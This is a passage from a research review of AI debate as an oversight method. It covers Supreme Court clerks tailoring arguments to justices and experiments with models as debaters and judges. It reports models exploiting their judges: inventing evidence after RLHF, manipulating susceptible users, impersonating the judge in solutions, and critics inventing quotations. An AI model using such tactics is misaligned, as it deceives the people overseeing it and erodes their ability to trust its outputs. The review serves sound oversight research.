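Black and Owens found that a justice's own former clerk has a 73% chance of winning that justice's vote, compared with 57% for a lawyer who never clerked. They describe the former clerk as "16 percent more likely" to win the vote, but the difference is 16 percentage points, a relative increase of 28%. The former clerk's chance is also 14 points higher than that of a lawyer who clerked for another justice. By comparison, earlier research based on the grades Justice Blackmun privately gave to oral arguments found that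 an argument two standard deviations better than average raised the chance of winning a vote by 12 points.

Lawyers appearing before their own former justice made up only 1.1% of the pairs, or a few hundred votes. The published interval of 71% to 74% therefore looks too narrow, since even a simple percentage based on 440 votes has a margin of error of about four points either way. But a gap of 14 or 16 points is too large to be sampling noise.

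The comparison with other justices' former clerks is more informative because those clerks are just as talented, know the Court's procedures just as well, and get jobs at the same firms. If any of these things explained the advantage former clerks have with their own justice, other justices' clerks would have it too, but they did no better than lawyers who had never clerked (the difference between 59% and 57% is not statistically significant). Black and Owens conclude that former clerks win their old justice's vote by knowing what matters to that justice.

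### Other explanations for the advantage

The justice may like the former clerk. Justices often stay close to their clerks for life, and a fond justice might give a weak argument the benefit of the doubt. A justice also knows from experience whether a former clerk can be trusted. Black and Owens found that lawyers did no better the more often they had appeared before a justice. But five hearings create a much weaker bond than a year in the same office, so this finding doesn't rule out affection or personal trust. An AI debater normally has no such history with its judge, so whatever part of the 16 points comes from goodwill won't carry over to AI debate.

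It is harder to tell whether a former clerk tailored his argument to a justice or simply thinks like her. Justices choose their clerks and then train them. Saunders had spent a year learning to reason and write the way Ginsburg did, so his arguments could have appealed to her without any deliberate tailoring. An AI debater trained entirely on one judge's verdicts could likewise learn to argue in ways that appeal to that judge without deliberately trying to.

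Former clerks don't seem to choose cases that are easier to win in general. If they did, they would win more votes from all nine justices, which they didn't. Black and Owens also found no tendency for former clerks to take the stronger side, on two measures of how clear the law was. But a client can choose a lawyer with one justice in mind. A company with a free-speech argument that a certain conservative justice is known to find attractive has good reason to hire that justice's former clerk, but might have won the vote with any lawyer. Controlling for whether a position is liberal or conservative would not account for this.

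*Former Roberts Court Clerks' Success Litigating Before the Supreme Court* (Feldman, 2017) gives some support to this explanation. Former clerks won their old justice's vote only about half the time, but more often when their position fitted the justice's ideology, so the match between case and justice seems to matter as well as the lawyer.

Black and Owens offer an example that fits both explanations. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the Court ruled 5–4 that a judge could not sentence a man for bank fraud under newer sentencing guidelines. Justice Kennedy surprisingly voted with the four liberals, and the winning lawyer was his former clerk. The lawyer may have known how to persuade him, or Peugh's side may have seen that Kennedy's vote could be won and chosen its lawyer for that reason.

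The same difficulty arises when the Court decides which cases to hear. Liu and Kastellec (2022) report in *The Revolving Door in Judicial Politics* that the Court accepts about 15–17% of petitions written by former clerks and 5–7% of those by comparable lawyers. They suggest that former clerks may write better petitions, that their names may signal an important case, or that they may be good at spotting cases the Court will take anyway. Their data can't separate these explanations. None of the three requires knowing an individual justice, because clerks of every justice spend much of their year reading petitions.

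Other political scientists analysed votes from the 1993 to 2014 terms and found a more general benefit. Former clerks arguing for the petitioner were about 12% more likely to win their old justice's vote, but also about 5% more likely to win the other justices' votes. For the respondent, the advantage was about 10% with the old justice and 5% with the others. The researchers controlled for lawyers' law schools and honours but didn't use matching. Respondents had the largest advantage, about 14.5%, with lawyers who had clerked only for a lower appeals court. Personal knowledge of a justice can't explain this, because these lawyers had never worked with one.

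In both studies, former clerks still do best with their own justice, though their extra advantage over other justices' clerks is at most about half as large in the second study as in the first. Personal knowledge probably explains some of this advantage, but nobody has measured how much remains after accounting for affection and the choice of cases.

### How much lawyers write for one justice

Lawyers have tailored arguments to individual judges for at least two centuries. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), which concerned the national bank, William Pinkney argued for a broad reading of Congress's powers that suited Chief Justice Marshall, and Marshall adopted it wholesale in the Court's opinion. But McAtee and McGuire (2007), in *Lawyers, Justices, and Issue Salience*, doubt that Pinkney changed the result. Marshall had long favoured a strong national government, and even before the hearing,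 people expected him to support the bank.

Lawyers have the most to gain from writing for one Supreme Court justice, often called the swing justice, when the other eight are evenly divided. The legal journalist Jeffrey Toobin, quoted in Political Wire's *How to Win Justice Kennedy's Vote* (2017), wrote that advocacy before the Court was "all about pandering to Justice Anthony Kennedy". He said this mostly meant talking about the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

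Feldman (2026), in *Were Briefs in the Supreme Court Tariff Case Written with Specific Justices in Mind?*, looked for such targeting in 44 briefs from the litigation over President Trump's tariffs. He divided each brief into segments of equal length and compared them with a profile of the themes, phrases and legal vocabulary associated with each justice. His measure was cosine similarity. If *aᵢ* is how often a word or phrase *i* occurs in the segment, and *bᵢ* how often it occurs in the justice's profile, then

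similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²).

Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Feldman also checked whether briefs leaned towards the justices nearest the Court's ideological centre, who are most likely to cast the swing vote.

He doesn't claim that targeting affects votes, and a brief can resemble a justice's writing without being aimed at that justice. For example, a brief about the exact wording of a statute will resemble the writing of a justice who cares about exact wording. The evidence of targeting would be stronger if, when the swing justice changed, briefs on the same subject began to resemble the new one's writing more. A debater could build a similar profile from anything its judge had written, though France has restricted such analysis of named judges.

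Citations are a more direct sign of targeting. Political scientists analysed more than 26,000 briefs filed between 1984 and 2015 and counted how often each side cited opinions by the median justice, the one in the ideological middle. More experienced lawyers cited these opinions more often, and the side that cited them more was more likely to win. Flattery may partly explain this, but so may existing law. If the median justice has already written opinions that favour one side, that side will cite them and will probably get that justice's vote too.

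Justices are generally less likely to vote for a side whose brief uses more emotional language. But male justices seem to penalise emotional language when the lawyer is a man and reward it when the lawyer is a woman. A lawyer who applied this finding would be tailoring the brief to male justices as a group, since they would need to know only the justice's sex.

### What advocates can control

The researchers who counted citations also estimated the combined effect of all the factors a side controls, by moving each one from its worst observed value to its best. This raised the estimated chance of winning from 1% to 89% in the least favourable circumstances, and from 53% to 99.9% in the most favourable.

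Neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.20 and p = 0.74), so these figures don't prove that advocacy decides cases. They also compare the worst and best values on every factor at once, and no real side is at either extreme. With more ordinary low and high values, the increases were 68 and 40 points, which also weren't significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence that briefs shape the wording of the Court's opinions was much stronger.

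Most of the factors would also be the same whoever sat on the Court, including the number of briefs, the lawyers' experience, clear writing, and discussion of a ruling's practical consequences. Citing the median justice was the clearest exception. This supports the view that most of what persuades one judge would also persuade another, although the researchers could hardly have detected tailoring to individual judges using measures that mostly ignored who the judges were.

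Justices with firm views seem hard for any advocate to move. McAtee and McGuire studied votes from 1977 to 1982. They give the example of a justice who would otherwise have a 67% chance of voting for the petitioner, roughly the Court's historical norm. If the petitioner's lawyer had argued three previous cases and the respondent's lawyer none, the estimated chance rose to 76%. With the experience reversed, it fell to 58%. In their fuller analysis, such experience helped only in less salient cases, which the justices presumably cared less about.

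This makes Kennedy, Toobin's swing justice, a slightly odd target, because lawyers put the most effort into winning his vote in famous cases, where advocacy seems to achieve least. A human judge in an AI debate about whether a drug prevents second heart attacks is probably more like a justice in an obscure case. She needs information and has no strong preference for either answer, so she can be persuaded.

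### Rehearsing against an artificial justice

Neal Katyal, who argued the tariff case for the businesses that had sued, later said in a TED talk that an AI system built by the company Harvey had helped him prepare. He said it was trained on every question the justices had asked at oral argument in 25 years. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "predicted a possible escape route" for winning over Chief Justice Roberts.

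The Court ruled 6–3 for Katyal's side. In Bloomberg Government's *Katyal's Boast of AI Role in Tariff Win Draws Swift Blowback* (2026), the law professor Mitu Gulati said it was hard to imagine the oral argument had changed anybody's vote. Even if it changed Roberts's vote, Katyal's side would have won 5–4 without him. Another law professor, Daniel Epps, thought Katyal had damaged his credibility with the justices by sounding as if he could manipulate them. In Rahman and colleagues' stock-ranking experiment, people noticed tailoring and didn't hold it against the AI. Justices who hear a lawyer publicly boast about tailoring an argument to them may be less forgiving, and so may a debate judge if Bob points out the tailoring to her.

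*AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested how well general-purpose models can imitate justices, using hearings in 62 cases from 2024. A model received the facts, the legal question, the hearing so far and the name of the justice who spoke next, and had to predict what that justice would say. Some versions also received a profile of the justice's philosophy and politics, and others could look up the justice's voting record.

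Human evaluators, including law students, often found the invented questions as convincing as the real ones. *Facts & Fictions* (2026), a later article by the same researchers, compares these results with Katyal's account. Most models touched on more than 60% of the legal issues the real justices raised, but even the best covered only 41% in detail. These figures pool the questions of all nine simulated justices, so a model could score well by reflecting the case well, without capturing how the justices differ.

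The simulated justices were also too agreeable, objecting less than 10% of the time when a lawyer suddenly began arguing for the other side. A debater that practised only on such a judge might learn tactics that a real judge would reject. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer systems have long overtaken, so these results are poor estimates of what a debater could now predict about its judge.

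### Pandering in school debating

A single judge can decide a competitive debate, unlike a Supreme Court case. Coaches in the United States teach students to adapt to that judge, for example by speaking slowly and avoiding jargon if the judge is a debater's parent. This can improve a debate by helping the judge follow more of it.

A former competitor who later taught Lincoln–Douglas, a one-against-one format, described a less healthy kind of adaptation. Students who researched thoroughly and spoke clearly were losing to less informed opponents who were more willing to pander to the judges. Many judges were recent debaters who accepted long lists of trivial objections and speech too fast for an ordinary listener to follow. A debater could win because the opponent ran out of time to answer one of the objections.

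This is one teacher's complaint, written to urge reform, and it includes no count of how often pandering won. It also concerns tastes that a pool of judges shared, so it is evidence of tailoring to a group. But the process it describes could matter for AI debate. Both sides adapted to the same judges, so neither necessarily gained on the other, yet students learned to argue worse. In the simple model of the judge's accuracy, *h* and *d* could stay equal while *t*, the advantage of truth, shrank. A researcher who checked only whether one side won more often would miss the drop in *t*.

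### What carries over to AI debate

As with amicus briefs, there is no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the clerks' advantage leads to worse rulings. In the simple model, moving a judge from 57% to 73% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds of her vote. If she would otherwise be right 73% of the time, she is right 57% of the time when only the dishonest debater has this advantage and 85% when only the honest debater has it. If each has it alone half the time, she averages 71%, barely below the original 73%.

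This assumes that the whole 16 points come from knowing the judge, so it is closer to an upper estimate than a forecast. It is still much larger than the effect in most experiments with personalised AI messages. The AIs in those experiments had at most a person's questionnaire answers and the current conversation, whereas a clerk has spent a year hearing a justice react candidly to other people's arguments. Justices are also few, famous and in office for decades. A developer could make it harder for a debater to learn as much about any one judge by keeping its judges anonymous and replacing them often.

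When one person judges a debate, winning her over decides the result. Winning over one justice matters less at the Supreme Court, where a former clerk who does so changes the result only if the other eight are split 4–4.

The clerks also kept their advantage even though a lawyer argued against them. That lawyer had seldom worked for the same justice, so while both lawyers could read the justice's published opinions and votes, usually only the former clerk knew what the justice said in private. The study therefore measures the value of knowing more about the judge than the opponent does. It provides little evidence about whether Bob can undo what Alice gains by tailoring, as the optimists expect, when both know the judge equally well.

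Two copies of one model would normally start with the same information about their judge, so neither would have the former clerk's advantage. A dishonest Alice could still use that information in ways an honest Bob can't, such as by inventing a famous doctor. No court could test whether this difference matters, because the test would need many cases in which both lawyers had clerked for the same justice and someone else knew the right answer.

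## Do AI models learn what their judge prefers?

Researchers have tested whether models learn a judge's preferences from a description of the judge, from what the judge writes, or from rewards in training. Most of these tests used models in place of human judges.

### Models told about their judge

Carro and colleagues (2025) had to establish what the models believed before they could describe judges who disagreed with them. They collected 300 questions, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any for which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

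Next, each model chose a side to defend, once after reading about a judge with the opposite view and once with no description of the judge. The models rarely abandoned their own answer without a description, but did so much more often with one, in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001 in each). The researchers had kept only questions that the models answered consistently, so these switches were probably not due to indecision.

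The models were instructed to convince the judge, so taking her side was a sensible way to comply. The result shows that models can work out what a described person would favour and act on it, but it doesn't show that they would do so without being asked to persuade. Expecting an opponent had no consistent effect. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

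In the debates that followed, all four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side in about 85% of the debates on any given question, whichever models were arguing. If Haiku shared the debaters' moral views, as a similarly trained model might, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too.

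Two other findings make this explanation more plausible. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, found that models scored a bare assertion that matched their trained beliefs higher than a well-crafted argument against it, even when told to judge only the rhetoric. When Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare single arguments by the same debater, it rated those that went against the debater's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The debaters may therefore have won with weaker arguments because Haiku already agreed with them. Their wins would then be evidence of how much a judge's prior beliefs matter, but not much evidence about honesty.

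### Agreeing with a listener who argues

A model can also infer a listener's opinion from what she writes. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 AI assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, from abortion to homeopathy. Another model played a user who supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. In one version the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion over five turns, and in the other the user only argued. A separate model then decided which side the assistant's last reply took.

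The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if its position followed the user's. The median rate was 50% when users asked for an opinion and 79% when they argued. Most assistants that seemed to have opinions when asked gave them up under sustained argument. Some of this could be a reasonable response to evidence, because the user presented the facts for only one side. Still, the same assistant took opposite sides of a question depending on which side the user took.

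But agreeing with a listener doesn't necessarily persuade her. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) studied spoken conversations between people and an AI. The AI was sycophantic in 98% of conversations when it had no position to promote, and in about 87% when the researchers told it to support one. Sycophancy had no detectable association with changes in people's opinions (p = 0.84), but the study had few conversations without sycophancy for comparison.

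A debater assigned an answer can't switch to the judge's conclusion. If the judge thinks the drug doesn't work, Alice still has to argue that it does. She can only agree with the judge on other points, such as drug companies' tendency to exaggerate, and try to build her case from there. None of these experiments tested whether this tactic wins debates.

### Learning from people's approval

In the experiments described so far, the models had not learned from the listener's verdicts. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when models are rewarded for approval. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the question answering, they used two reward models. One imitated the verdicts of human judges from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, and the other imitated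 the preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on simple tests.

They then hired 35 people to check answers about the passages and 10 students to check the programs. They gave the checkers three minutes per answer and ten per program, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The checkers approved the models' work more often after training, although it was hardly more accurate than before. The table shows how often they gave the wrong verdict and how often they accepted wrong work.

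| Source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong work accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts of earlier debate judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of a program | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The model trained to write programs produced code too tangled to read easily, so the students relied on their own tests instead, which the faulty programs often passed.

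None of the checkers had supplied the verdicts that shaped the reward, so they must have been fooled through a weakness they shared with the people who had, or with people in general. This is general exploitation, because what was learned from one group also worked on another.

But the experiment may not show what ordinary training does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that, they argue, made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, though they acknowledge that their own evidence is only partial. The original study still shows that people can be fooled in this way, because the checkers did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. It is much less certain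 that a properly built training run would produce such models.

### Singling out a susceptible minority

A model trained on everyone's feedback may still learn to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, on simulated users' ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained it to give more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

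In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist, and users told it they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and the others preferred responsible advice. The chatbot saw background information about each user, but no label saying which kind of user it had. The researchers had written this information to suggest either that the user was gullible and depended on the chatbot, or that the user made independent decisions.

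The chatbot learned to use these hints. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it encouraged them and gave the others appropriate advice. Such a small group can affect what a chatbot learns because targeting it loses no approval from other users. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 50 percentage points among the susceptible 2% and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would lose almost nine points on average, while one that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain one point.

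Such behaviour is also hard to detect. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using other models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

The chatbot learned to recognise a type of person, so this is tailoring to a group. It is also the clearest evidence that a model can learn to read people in training and then apply that skill to strangers. However, the hints in the experiment were fairly plain, and the users were models following instructions. There was also no debate, in which an opponent could have told the user what the drugs would do to her.

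### Training against a single model judge

In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment on competition mathematics, the solver was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged every answer. The judge was not updated during training. It could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, and the solver soon did better than that.

When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge, or the critic its instructions told it to expect. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared that the problem itself was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.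 Kenton and colleagues report that every model they trained alone against a model judge learned to exploit the judge.

Adding a critic prevented most of this. The judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth as at the start, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. At its best, the solver was right 74.7% of the time with a critic and 72.6% without one. A solver rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between that solver and the one without a critic. The two-point difference is probably less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they were calculated as if several attempts at the same problem were independent.

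The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak because, on questions without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

The critic learned some bad habits. The researchers had instructed it to be an honest broker and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack. It found real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and easily swayed the judge. Even with the stronger judge, the researchers had to cap the length of the critic's speeches to stop it from winning by saying more.

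Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. They kept the solver fixed and rewarded the critic only when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly. When they instead rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. Recognising the truth was therefore easier for it to learn than convincing this judge of it. The honest side's gain from fitting its arguments to the judge, *h* in the simple model of the judge's accuracy, would then grow slowly.

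What a debater learns about its judge may also carry over to new subjects. When the researchers trained a solver on correct answers, it did much better on problems it had practised than on new ones. When they trained it on the judge's verdicts, the gap in reward between practised and new problems was much smaller. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas the mathematical skills needed differ from problem to problem. For example, a debater that learned in medical debates that famous names impress a judge could use this in a debate about transport.

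The solver had effectively learned to appeal to one particular judge model without reading a description of it. Some of its tricks would probably work on other models too, but identifying them would require a second judge, as in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues.

### Critics that mislead the judge

A similar experiment had a less reassuring result. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose and criticise solutions to competition problems, with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. The proposals became more accurate during training. With this weak judge, debate did better than training a proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but worse than training on the correct answers.

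The judge, however, became much less reliable after the first 50 steps of training in the longer version of the debate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call every proposal inadequate in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed that the proposal looked correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With Qwen3-30B itself as judge, the same thing happened more slowly.

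The proposals kept improving even though the judge got worse, because training depends on how one proposal does compared with another. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 60% of correct proposals and 90% of wrong ones. Most correct proposals lose, but a correct one still wins four times as often as a wrong one, so training still favors correct proposals. This may be acceptable if the final product is a model that only proposes solutions, but not if people rely on the verdict itself, for example to decide whether a drug works.

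Several differences between the two experiments could explain their different results. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. When nearly every proposal is correct, an honest critic has almost no errors to find and can win only by misleading the judge. Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. Their published results come from one training run of each kind, and they put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the lone proposer.

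It is also unclear how much the critic's own training contributes. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 20 answers to each of ten programming questions and kept the one the judge liked best. Without a critic, this selection made answers more likely to win but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the best criticisms as well brought only small gains, which were not statistically significant. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't train alongside the solver did not help.

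The judge in all three experiments was a model, and people have different weaknesses. If a person read in a solution that the judge was already convinced, they would probably become suspicious. But people get tired, care about being right, and may resent correction. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a person overseeing a far more capable AI could fail in other ways. They also expect a model judge to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery on questions of value than in mathematics.

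### When it pays to know the type of judge

A made-up example shows how much a debater could gain by matching its style to the judge. Suppose 60% of judges are impressed by well-known doctors (type A) and 40% by statistics (type B). Alice, a debater, can write for either type. She wins 70% of debates when her style matches the judge's type and 40% when it doesn't.

If Alice always names doctors, she wins 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% of her debates. If she always uses statistics, she wins 52%. If she knows each judge's type, she wins 70%.

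Usually she would have to guess. If she guesses correctly with probability *q*, whichever type the judge is, her chance of winning is

0.7*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.3*q*.

| What Alice does | Debates won |
|---|---|
| Always writes for type B | 52% |
| Always writes for type A | 58% |
| Guesses the type, correctly 80% of the time | 64% |
| Knows the type | 70% |

Guessing the judge's type beats the best single style only if *q* is above 60%, because always assuming type A is already correct for 60% of judges. A guess from weak evidence, such as the judge's age, may not be accurate enough, which fits the poor results of the falsely tailored messages in Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment.

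More generally, let *m* be the share of judges of the more common type, *q* the chance of guessing a judge's type correctly, and *w* and *l* the chances of winning with the right and the wrong style. Compared with using the best single style for every judge, guessing changes the chance of winning by (*w* − *l*)(*q* − *m*). A perfect guesser gains (*w* − *l*)(1 − *m*), which is the maximum and equals 12 points in this example. If 90% of judges were type A, the maximum gain would be three points. Tailoring therefore helps most when judges differ a lot and no type dominates, and it helps little if nearly everyone responds to the same style, as the third view holds.

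All these gains assume that Bob doesn't fit his own style to the judge.

### What anonymous verdicts can teach

Suppose a developer pools the verdicts of all these judges and removes their names. If the debates contain no hint of a judge's type, the records show only that naming doctors wins 58% of the time and citing statistics 52%, not that there are two types of judge. Training will push Alice towards naming doctors for everyone, including the 40% of judges with whom statistics work better.

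This changes if judges can write comments. Suppose type B judges always ask for numbers after the first round, and type A judges never do. In the same anonymous records, statistics now win 70% of debates after such a request, while naming doctors wins 40%. A debater can learn to switch styles without knowing who any of the judges are, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to recognise susceptible users. It may learn this quickly. A statistician would need about 2,100 verdicts, split evenly between the styles, to have an 80% chance of detecting the overall difference between 58% and 52%, but only about 80 verdicts from judges who had asked for numbers to detect the difference between 70% and 40%. A model would take longer, because it would first have to discover which of the judge's many remarks matters.

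A debater can't learn a judge's quirks from pooled verdicts if those quirks never show in the debate. If the judge in the drug debate distrusts percentages but never mentions it, the debater can't link her verdicts to each other, and each looks like a new person's. Removing names therefore hides her unstated quirks from the debater, but not the preferences she reveals as she judges. Removing names works less well if she is one of only a few judges or writes in a recognisable way.

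Anonymity also doesn't protect the reward predictor that stands in for human judges in training. Thousands of people may have contributed to it, but the debater trains against a single judge that never changes and gives as many verdicts as training requires. The debater can learn that judge's quirks as thoroughly as the solver learned those of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of these quirks will be weaknesses that the contributors share. Others will be the predictor's own errors, and tricks that exploit those may fail on human judges.

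## Does an opposing debater correct a biased or manipulated judge?

Judges often come to a debate with beliefs of their own, some of them wrong. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, hearing both sides made such judges more accurate on average. But in another 2026 experiment, rhetorical tricks shifted judges' verdicts even though an opponent was arguing the other side.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

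Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited US residents with opposing views about COVID-19 as judges. From 650 survey respondents, they selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Either group's beliefs could mislead it. For example, someone who trusts masks might wrongly reject that claim.

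GPT-4o argued both sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either debater after each round. Both debaters could cite web pages. The researchers supplied pages of misinformation as well as reliable ones, so a citation didn't show who was right, unlike the certified quotations in the hidden-story experiments. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with models as judges.

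Mainstream judges were about 15 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the gap was about five points and not statistically significant. Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups, so these gaps don't show that it works best for people whose beliefs are mostly sound. The groups differed in how they responded to consultancy, which made mainstream judges more than seven points less accurate and sceptics five points more accurate. This difference may be due to chance, since a test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

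Another weakness of the comparison with consultancy is that the debate judges may have been better at weighing arguments. All 68 people judged consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 started with about the same accuracy as the full group, so they probably knew no more about COVID-19.

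Carro and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by having each participant judge only once. They analysed answers from 507 people in five experiments on ten topics that most people know little about, such as planets around other stars, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. Each person first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose each. The participants then judged a narrower claim. For instance, someone who thinks that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably believe that in the 1970s the United States merely funded research into supersonic passenger flights. In fact, it banned such flights, which restricted an existing market.

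Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In the debate about this claim, the honest side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976. The other side replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same claim again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people who talked to a lone consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In the debate group, accuracy rose most among people with the false general belief, from 20% to 44%, which still left them wrong more often than right. Among those with the true belief, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither increase was significant on its own.

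The rules may have made lying harder than necessary. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with the general statement for its side, to keep the two from drifting towards the same position in different words. The dishonest debater therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. Without this rule, it could have admitted that Concorde flew and lied only about the ban.

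Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the claim they had just read about. This suggests that they learned something about the topic and didn't just pick the better debater. But their accuracy was not significantly better than guessing (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%).

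### Keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones

Accuracy can rise because more judges give up wrong answers or because fewer give up right ones. The table separates these two effects using the published counts from both studies. It shows how many judges changed their answer among those who started out right and among those who started out wrong.

| Judges | Setting | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
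|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical | Consultancy | 25% | 49% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical | Debate | 17% | 46% |
| Science and technology claims | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Science and technology claims | Debate | 11% | 35% |

Judges gave up wrong answers about as often after consultancy as after debate. The opposing debater mainly kept judges who already had the right answer from being talked out of it. This effect was smaller among sceptics, whose changes of mind did not differ significantly between the two settings.

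The COVID-19 figures also show that an opponent makes both honest and lying persuaders less successful, but hurts the liars proportionally much more. When a lone consultant contradicted a judge, it changed her mind 75% of the time if it was honest and 51% if it was lying. In a debate, one side always contradicts the judge's first answer, and that side changed her mind about 45% of the time if it was honest and 15% if it was lying. This is good evidence that truth has an advantage in debate, at least against GPT-4o when it hasn't been trained on the judges' verdicts.

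In the drug debate, Bob could therefore help a judge who already doubts the drug a lot. A judge who believes in it is harder to correct because Alice defends that belief, and a firmer belief may be harder to change. Rahman and colleagues found that among people who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, 33% gave it up after a debate and 42% after consultancy, though the difference was not significant.

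### When the adviser is usually right

Unlike the consultants in these experiments, a real AI adviser is usually right, so people learn to trust it, and that trust creates a different bias. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on this bias. In the first, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. They knew it was usually right, and its own answers were correct 75% of the time. Half the participants also read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it.

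People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who had not, but the difference was not significant. They did rely less on the AI, whose help raised the odds they gave its answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others. They were also right more often when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned that analysis. So reading two arguments may reduce people's trust in a mistaken adviser, even if the arguments don't respond to each other.

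In the second experiment, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions. As before, 75% of the answers were right. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received the AI's suggestions about what to check. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. One participant reasoned that the AI must be correct because nothing had specifically disputed its answer.

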